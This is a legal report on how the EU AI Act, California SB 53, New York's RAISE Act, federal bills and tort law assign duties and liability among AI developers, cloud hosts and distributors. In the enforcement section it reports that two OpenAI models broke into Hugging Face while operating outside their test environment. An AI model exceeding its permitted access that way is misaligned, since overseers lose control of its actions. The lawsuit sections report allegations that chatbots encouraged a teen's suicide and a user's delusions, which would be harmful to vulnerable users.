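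The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the system's original provider to give such a company documentation, a description of known weaknesses and access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly said that its system must not become a high-risk one. Outside suppliers of models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider will get.

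The word "services" is broad enough to include hosting, so Basalt might need such an agreement with Cobalt. The Act doesn't make clear whether hosting counts, but even if it does, Basalt would owe Cobalt only cooperation. The Omnibus postponed this whole part of the Act until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Code of Practice

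The Act doesn't specify how much testing or security is enough. Independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code. Those that do can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

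Signing the code doesn't prove compliance. The Omnibus says codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All the main cloud partners are on the list, but each also develops its own models. The Code sets out what a provider does about its own models, so Amazon's signature shouldn't be read as a promise about Claude.

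### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, would be one of these models if Anthropic sold it in the EU at launch.

The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine therefore depends on which company is the provider. At the pace of their 2026 revenues, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $1 billion for Anthropic and about $11 billion for Microsoft.

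The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, is the better source for the date.

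The duty to report incidents had already become an issue in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while operating outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends partly on whether the models were on the market. Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model's release, but the guidelines apply the systemic-risk duties from the start of the main training run, and it isn't obvious how to reconcile the two.

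*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Article 93 directs such measures at the provider, so if the Commission told OpenAI to withdraw a model, OpenAI might still be unable to make Microsoft stop using its licensed copy.

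A company that builds products on someone else's model can now complain to the AI Office if the provider's documentation or security falls short. Microsoft could in principle complain about OpenAI this way, although a partner with billions of dollars at stake has less confrontational ways to raise a problem. The AI Office also has limited capacity to follow up. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

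### Who supervises the finished product

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise many of the products built on them. Under Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same provider developed both the system and its model, or if their providers belong to the "same undertaking". Exceptions apply in several areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

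For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

Parliament wanted to cover any "group of undertakings", according to a comparison of the drafts on Mondaq, but the final text uses the Council's wording. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* paraphrases that wording as the same corporate group, which may be too loose. In EU competition law, an undertaking is a single economic unit, and two companies usually belong to the same undertaking only if one has decisive influence over the other. If the AI Act uses the word in the same way, Microsoft and OpenAI are probably separate undertakings, since the Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft did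 not control OpenAI.

The AI Office would then supervise Google's Gemini app, because Google makes both the app and the model. National authorities would normally supervise a version of Copilot that ran on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but the AI Office would supervise one that ran on Microsoft's own model. The AI Office would also supervise any version built into Bing, whichever model it used, because the Omnibus puts the office in charge of AI in very large search engines.

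## Who is the "developer" under United States law?

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, so the main safety duties come from the states. California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53's main definition of a developer depends on who trained the model, unlike the EU's definition of a provider, which depends partly on whose name is on it.

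The Act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The customer in the earlier example, with its 10,000 rented chips, would need about 290 days to perform that many operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

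| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Publish a transparency report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety policy | None required | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", review it yearly, and explain material changes within 30 days |
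| Incidents and risks | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Honesty | Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Make no misleading statements about compliance with the framework |
| Staff | Don't silence or punish safety staff who report dangers | Run an anonymous reporting channel |
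| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The $60,000 invoice fraud is far too small to qualify. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. If a thief copied Alder's model from Basalt's data centre and nobody was harmed as a result, Alder would not have to report it.

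A company that only hosts or sells another company's model has no duties under SB 53. Members of the public can report incidents, so Basalt could report what it finds in its logs. But Alder's 15 days to report an incident begin only when Alder discovers it, which may never happen if Basalt keeps quiet. Alder has more reason to worry about its framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. If Alder promises in the framework to protect those weights wherever they are, a lapse by Basalt could put Alder in breach. Alder therefore needs a matching promise from Basalt in their contract.

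Alder doesn't have to publish a transparency report before letting Basalt test a model, because giving another company access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Giving Basalt the model to sell probably does count as deployment.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and doesn't limit this to the developer's own models. Under a literal reading, a cloud company that had trained a frontier model of its own would also have to publish a report on Claude when it began selling Claude. The legislature probably didn't intend this, because the report summarises risk assessments made under the developer's framework, which covers only the developer's own models.

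### Who "initiated" the training?

In the EU, Basalt is the provider of Basalt One, the model it commissions from Alder. Under California's SB 53, Alder is a frontier developer because it did the training, and Basalt may be one too if it "initiated" the training. The law doesn't define "initiated".

On a broad reading, "initiate" means to cause something to begin, and Basalt's order did that. The legislature also told courts to construe the Act liberally. On a narrow reading, the word covers a developer that has started a training run but not finished it, so that the developer's duties apply before the model is complete.

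The narrow reading fits the rest of the definition better, because the definition also requires that the same person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Basalt paid for a finished model, and Alder used the computers. But if Basalt also reserved the chips, approved the training plan and gave the order to start, a court could reasonably decide that Basalt had initiated the training. Both companies would then have a frontier developer's duties, since SB 53 doesn't limit those duties to one company per model.

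An ordinary investor is less directly involved in training. Amazon and Google have paid for much of Anthropic's computing, but no published term lets them choose which models Anthropic trains. A partner that provided money only for a particular training run would be harder to distinguish from a customer ordering a model.

Someone could also argue that a compute supplier uses the computing power, since its machines perform every operation. But in the ordinary sense the customer uses it, much as someone who rents a van drives it.

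It is also unclear who the developer is when two companies each do part of the training. Say Alder trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Basalt trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. If each company counts only the computing it used itself, neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report on the model. If Basalt also has to count the computing Alder used, Basalt is a frontier developer and Alder isn't.

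The second approach prevents partners from avoiding the law by splitting the work, but it covers too much. Anyone who briefly fine-tuned a model already above 10²⁶ could become a frontier developer, if the change was material. The European Commission avoids this with its one-third guideline, but SB 53 sets no minimum. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's similarly worded law covers them.

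### When an investor's revenue counts

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a frontier developer earns $300 million a year, and a cloud company with revenue of $200 billion has invested $4 billion in it. The cloud company's revenue counts with the developer's only if one of them controls the other or a third party controls both.

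| Relationship | Revenue that counts | Is the developer large? |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company has a stake but no control | $300 million | No |
| The cloud company controls the developer | $200.3 billion | Yes |
| One parent company controls both | At least $200.3 billion | Yes |
| One fund holds shares in both but controls neither | $300 million | No |
| The developer controls another firm that earns $250 million | $550 million | Yes |

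If the cloud company controls the developer, the cloud company's revenue moves the developer into the higher class, but the duties still fall only on the company that trained the model.

The test makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose own revenues are far above $500 million, but it matters for a young developer with an expensive model and few customers. Only large developers can be fined under SB 53, so a developer below the threshold would have to publish a transparency report but would face no such fine for failing to do so.

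SB 53 doesn't define control either. Its definition of an affiliate is nearly the same as the one in US securities regulators' Rule 405, which defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or otherwise. A California court might borrow that meaning, which would make exclusive supply contracts and veto rights relevant even when the investor has no votes.

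The UK ruling on Microsoft and OpenAI would be useful evidence in such a case because it describes which decisions each company could block. But the CMA was applying UK merger law to the facts of early 2025. California's attorney general could cite its finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, and the developer could cite its finding that Microsoft did not have de facto control. The court would still have to decide what "control" means in SB 53.

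California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "affiliate". The department must also consider whether people other than the developer can verify that the law covers a company, and a compute supplier's records could help them do so.

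### New York's version

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of frontier developer, large frontier developer and affiliate almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the New York and California laws with a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, which was awaiting signature when the article appeared.

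New York's original definition would have suited cloud partnerships better. According to Cooley, it covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A start-up with no revenue but a rich cloud partner would easily have met that test, whoever controlled it. The original also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. At least one cloud company planned to do this with its partner's model, so the rule could have affected these partnerships. The amendment removed both rules, along with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

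Unlike SB 53, the amended Act defines "person", and the definition includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". If Alder and Basalt each supplied half the computing for a model, New York could treat them as one frontier developer and add the two halves together. It would be less clear which of them had to file the reports.

New York also gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident. They must report within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has. The 72 hours could therefore begin with a warning from Basalt, before Alder had finished investigating. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, but that wouldn't excuse a late report.

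The biggest addition is a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more.

As a result, OpenAI will have to name Microsoft if it is still privately held when it files. Anthropic won't have to name Amazon or Google, because it went public six weeks before the law takes effect and each of them holds less than 15%. Anthropic's prospectus describes those stakes, but New York's regulator will have to look there to find them. The statement also covers only owners, not contracts, so it won't show who supplies the chips or holds a licence to the weights.

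Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer must renew its statement every two years, after any material change, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The last condition refers to ownership of the model, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, paraphrases it as a change in ownership. A licence like Microsoft's wouldn't trigger that condition, because OpenAI still owns its models.

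The Act doesn't transfer the developer's duties to a buyer. Suppose Alder sells its model outright to Basalt. Basalt hasn't trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer unless it trains the model further. Alder trained the model, but its duty is to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and it could argue that the model is no longer its own. If a court agreed, nobody would have to report incidents involving the model.

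Another passage sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without a current disclosure, but it probably doesn't apply to a cloud host. A cloud company running Claude in a New York data centre arguably operates it, but the penalty concerns a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The host's choice of location can still affect the developer, since the Act covers any frontier model operating even partly in the state.

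### California's abandoned rules for computing clusters

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given compute suppliers duties of their own, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. An analysis of the June version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), describes rules for anyone operating a "computing cluster". The term covered a set of closely networked machines that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Even if each of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example had a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach only a tenth of the 10²⁰ threshold.

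The bill would have required the operator to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and to find out what the computing was for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines used for the training. As a host, Basalt would have had a safety duty, but that duty concerned training and wouldn't have required Basalt to look for invoice fraud.

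The June version also required cluster operators to publish uniform prices, with exceptions for public bodies and non-commercial research. That requirement would have been hard to reconcile with the private discounts that FTC staff found in the cloud partnerships.

Another rule was meant to stop companies from using their corporate structure to avoid paying, as Alder might have done by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no money. The bill directed courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, or if their structure would frustrate penalties or court orders. The companies would then have been jointly liable. Because the rule applied to affiliates, an independent cloud partner was less exposed to it than a parent company.

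SB 53 has neither rule. SB 1047 also defined a developer as someone who "performs the initial training", which plainly excludes a customer who only commissions a model. SB 53's change to "initiated" somewhat supports the broad reading of that word, though the legislature may only have wanted to cover unfinished training runs.

### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three main proposals in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version, which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same phrase as California, "has trained, or initiated the training of", and has no category for hosts or distributors.

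The July text instead counts a frontier developer as large if, over three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer with revenue of $300 million a year would be large as soon as it had spent $1 billion, whoever controlled it. The spending would count even if the money came from its cloud partner and went straight back to that partner for computing. This is a much better test for cloud partnerships than California's, because a developer's spending is easier to establish than who controls it.

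A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone, so it would almost certainly qualify without counting any affiliates. This matters because the bill's definition of an affiliate is badly drafted. Read literally, it covers only control through an intermediary, so a company that owned a developer directly wouldn't be its affiliate.

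Large developers would need a yearly audit by an auditor with no financial interest in them. Amazon couldn't audit Anthropic, for example, because it owns part of the company. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety work. Unlike the state laws, the bill treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. If the weights were stolen from Basalt's data centre, Alder would have to report the theft.

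The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover development, deployment and internal use, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Because these powers apply to the developer, an order to OpenAI might not cover Microsoft's licensed copy, as in the EU, unless Microsoft also counted as that model's frontier developer.

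Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her. She released a summary of the new version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The revised bill and the other two proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

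Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If two companies can release the same model separately, as OpenAI and Microsoft can, it would matter a good deal whether one approval covered both releases.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and would let the commerce secretary block a release. It would also let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or restrict the "inputs" to their development. Computing power is one such input, so a restriction could reduce how much of it a cloud partner can sell to a developer, even if the order went only to the developer.

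Hashim and colleagues compare three bills and describe duties for AI companies, but mention none for hosts or distributors. Their comparison is short and could easily have left them out. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

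### Licences for remotely used chips

Export law can impose duties on a company that has never trained a model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. The rule applies based on where the chips are and who uses them, regardless of who trains, owns or sells the resulting model.

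Under US export law, the company that exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled item generally needs the licence. For chips shipped to a foreign data centre, that would normally be the seller. The data centre's operator knows more about who will rent the chips, so the seller has to ask the operator about its customers before shipping. An operator that moved its own chips to another country could need a licence itself. The Chinese company renting the machines exports nothing, so it normally wouldn't apply for one.

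## Who can be sued when the model causes harm?

A developer that breaks California's SB 53 may have to pay a fine, but the money doesn't go to people the model has harmed. They have to bring their own claims, usually under tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Congress hasn't set a common rule for AI, so most American claims depend on state law. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

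The developer is the obvious company to sue. A claimant may also want to sue the developer's cloud partner, because the partner contributed to the harm or because the developer can't pay.

### Routes to a cloud partner

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take care, and so caused the injury. Duty is usually the hardest of these to prove when the company has never dealt with the claimant. Florida courts impose a duty on a company whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, if the company can control that risk. In the invoice case, Basalt could have controlled the risk because it had the logs, but it would argue that Cobalt's customer created the risk. The building firm would have a further problem because courts seldom award negligence damages to a stranger whose loss is purely financial.

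A company can also acquire a legal duty by volunteering to do safety work for somebody else. Many American courts hold that a company that does this work carelessly can be liable for physical harm to outsiders if its carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on the work. A cloud company that reviews a model before release, or reads suspicious prompts, therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by not doing so.

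Product liability can apply even to a company that took care. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, its maker can be liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, and the combination made the product defective. Chips that calculate correctly aren't defective, so a claimant suing a compute supplier would probably have to prove that the supplier participated in this way.

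A partner is liable for aiding and abetting if the developer committed a wrong, the partner actually knew about it, and the partner gave substantial assistance. Showing that the partner should have known isn't enough, so Basalt's three weeks of unread logs wouldn't prove knowledge. Routine services don't count as substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim against social networks whose services the Islamic State had used in the same way as everyone else.

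Agency or a joint venture can make one company liable for another's wrongs. An agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under its control. OpenAI fits that description poorly, because the CMA found that it chose its own models. Even when there is an agency relationship, the principal is seldom liable for physical harm caused by an independent contractor. For a joint venture, Florida courts look for a common purpose, joint control, a shared ownership interest, a right to share profits and a duty to share losses. Microsoft receives part of OpenAI's revenue, but no published term requires it to cover OpenAI's losses.

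Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay a company's debts. In Florida, the claimant must show that the shareholders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Amazon's non-voting 14.6% stake in Anthropic falls far short of meeting this test by itself.

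### The claims against Google

Megan Garcia tried several of these routes against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

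Garcia alleged that the founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google, which refused to release it in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. They left that November to start the company. In May 2023 Google began supplying it with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

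Google asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. In her May 2025 ruling, Conway therefore decided what Garcia could try to prove, and did not find that Google had done any of it.

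Conway allowed the component claim to proceed. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway thought this was enough to suggest that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She reasoned that Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had already made public.

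Conway allowed the aiding-and-abetting claim for similar reasons. Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, so a jury might infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs and offered them only to sophisticated customers.

The inference about knowledge is the weaker part of this reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Conway couldn't yet consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problem after 2021. Evidence of such fixes might have defeated the claim later. A company could also know that an early model was risky without knowing that another company's app, released a year later, was defective.

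The reasoning about chips matters beyond this case because every frontier model needs them. If supplying essential, customised computing counts as substantial participation, Amazon and Microsoft would be exposed to liability for the models they help to train. But Conway also relied on Google's alleged contribution to the model itself and its close relationship with the company, so a court could easily refuse to extend her reasoning to an ordinary host. Other courts don't have to follow her reasoning at all.

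The negligence claim also survived, because Conway held that "Defendants, by releasing Character A.I. to the public," had created a foreseeable risk they could control. She didn't explain separately how Google had released or controlled an app that another company ran, so the ruling is a poor guide to a cloud partner's duty.

All the defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not so far as they concerned ideas or expressions within it. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and left the founders free to argue again that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia had asked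 the court to disregard the corporate form only to establish jurisdiction over the founders.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* said that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google hadn't designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether it knew of a defect, or whether the app had caused the death.

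### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said it could not continue in its present form because of its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also mentions significant revenue struggles. The lawsuits were therefore one of several causes, and the company might have failed without them.

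Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They cited more than 20 million monthly users. They reserved the states' right to object to a sale but didn't ask for money.

Character Technologies filed under Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure for reorganising or selling a company. A filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and injured people usually have to wait for payment alongside its other unsecured creditors. Bot Mutiny reports that the company lists more than 200 creditors, so injured users may have to share the proceeds of any sale with many others.

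The halt normally protects only the bankrupt company, so a claimant can continue against a partner like Google. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a reorganisation plan can't release other defendants without the claimants' consent. But the claimant needs a valid claim against the partner, because a developer's bankruptcy doesn't transfer its liability to the company that supplied its chips.

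### Suits against Microsoft

The most serious allegations against Microsoft concern Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's paranoid delusions and that Microsoft reviewed and approved the model, GPT-4o, before its release (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*, 2025). It also alleges that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut its safety testing short (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son* (Kang, 2025) describes Microsoft as a shareholder accused of approving an unsafe version.

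The estate's theory therefore concerns Microsoft's own conduct and doesn't depend on Microsoft controlling OpenAI, which is sensible given the CMA's findings. If the allegation is true, the estate could argue that Microsoft took on safety work and did it carelessly. It would still have to prove what the review covered and that an objection from Microsoft would have changed the release, which the history of the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board leaves in doubt.

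In February 2026, a judge combined this suit with eleven others against OpenAI, over the objection of Adams's estate (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge suspended most work on all twelve until a trial judge was assigned, and didn't consider Microsoft's role. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the group. The claims about what Microsoft knew of the testing are still unproven.

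Soelberg's own estate has sued in federal court over the same deaths. Courthouse News lists OpenAI companies and Altman as the defendants, but not Microsoft. OpenAI asked the federal judge to stop or dismiss the case because of the state suit, but he refused in April 2026. Daily Journal (2026) explains that the federal case focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide, while the state case focuses on the killing. The federal court could find that ChatGPT was defective without deciding anything about Microsoft.

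A second injury suit names both OpenAI and Microsoft. A Pennsylvania woman who blames ChatGPT for severe psychiatric harm filed it in San Francisco on 5 March 2026. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that she accuses both companies of rushing the product to market without adequate safeguards. This accusation is broader than the one about signing off on GPT-4o, and it may be harder to prove against Microsoft, which didn't run ChatGPT.

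Authors and publishers have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Smith's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* describes ten consolidated lawsuits alleging that the companies used copyrighted work to train the models behind ChatGPT. The New York Times, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that Microsoft built and ran the computers used for the copying, so its case relies partly on Microsoft's role as compute supplier. In October 2025 the judge refused to dismiss a claim over ChatGPT's outputs, but the authors still have to prove it.

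Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company came closest to a verdict on Microsoft's liability. Musk, an early donor, claimed that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's founders break the terms of a charitable trust. In January 2026 the judge dismissed two other claims against Microsoft but sent the aiding-and-abetting claim to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors therefore never considered whether Microsoft had assisted a wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which left that question undecided.

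State governments have concentrated on OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued it on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about its products' safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. This kind of accusation depends on who made the statements, so it is hard to use against a company that only supplied the computers. A distributor that advertised the same model as safe would be more exposed.

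### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market from that date, while older ones stay under rules from 1985. An update that substantially modifies an older product can bring it under the new rules.

The Directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use through the cloud, which settles a long argument. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. Disclosure could help a claimant who needs evidence that is divided among a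 developer, a host and a distributor.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. The building firm couldn't recover its $60,000 this way because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A family in the position of Suzanne Adams's could claim even though she hadn't been talking to the chatbot.

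The Directive defines a manufacturer more broadly than the AI Act defines a provider. A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has one developed, *or* presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product. If Microsoft sold OpenAI's model under a Microsoft name, Microsoft would be a manufacturer under the Directive, but OpenAI would probably remain the provider under the AI Act.

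The maker of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product, if that manufacturer integrated the component or authorised its integration. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI could use this defence if, for example, a customer had instructed it to remove a safeguard.

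A component can also be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Hosting arguably qualifies, since a cloud model cannot run without it. But the service itself must still be defective. Basalt would be at more risk of liability if it had promised to filter dangerous requests and its filter had failed than if its chips had run Alder's model correctly.

Distributors are liable only if the claimant can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online platform where consumers buy from other traders, but only if an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader it controls, was supplying the product. Cloud marketplaces sell mostly to businesses, so the platform rule will seldom matter to them. The distributor rule might matter, because it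 covers all software, while the AI Act's definition of a distributor leaves out companies that sell only access to a model.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the company that imports its product is liable too. The European arm of a cloud company could be an importer if it were the first to put an American developer's model on the EU market. It isn't clear how courts will apply this rule, which was written for shipped goods, to software that may stay on servers outside the EU.

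The table applies these rules to the invented companies, supposing that the model injures a person in France.

| What the companies did | Whom the injured person can probably sue |
|---|---|
| Cobalt sold its own assistant, built on Alder's model | Cobalt, and Alder if the model was defective |
| Basalt sold Alder's model under the name Basalt One | Basalt and Alder |
| Basalt resold the model under Alder's name | Alder; also Basalt if it was the importer or failed to name a responsible company |
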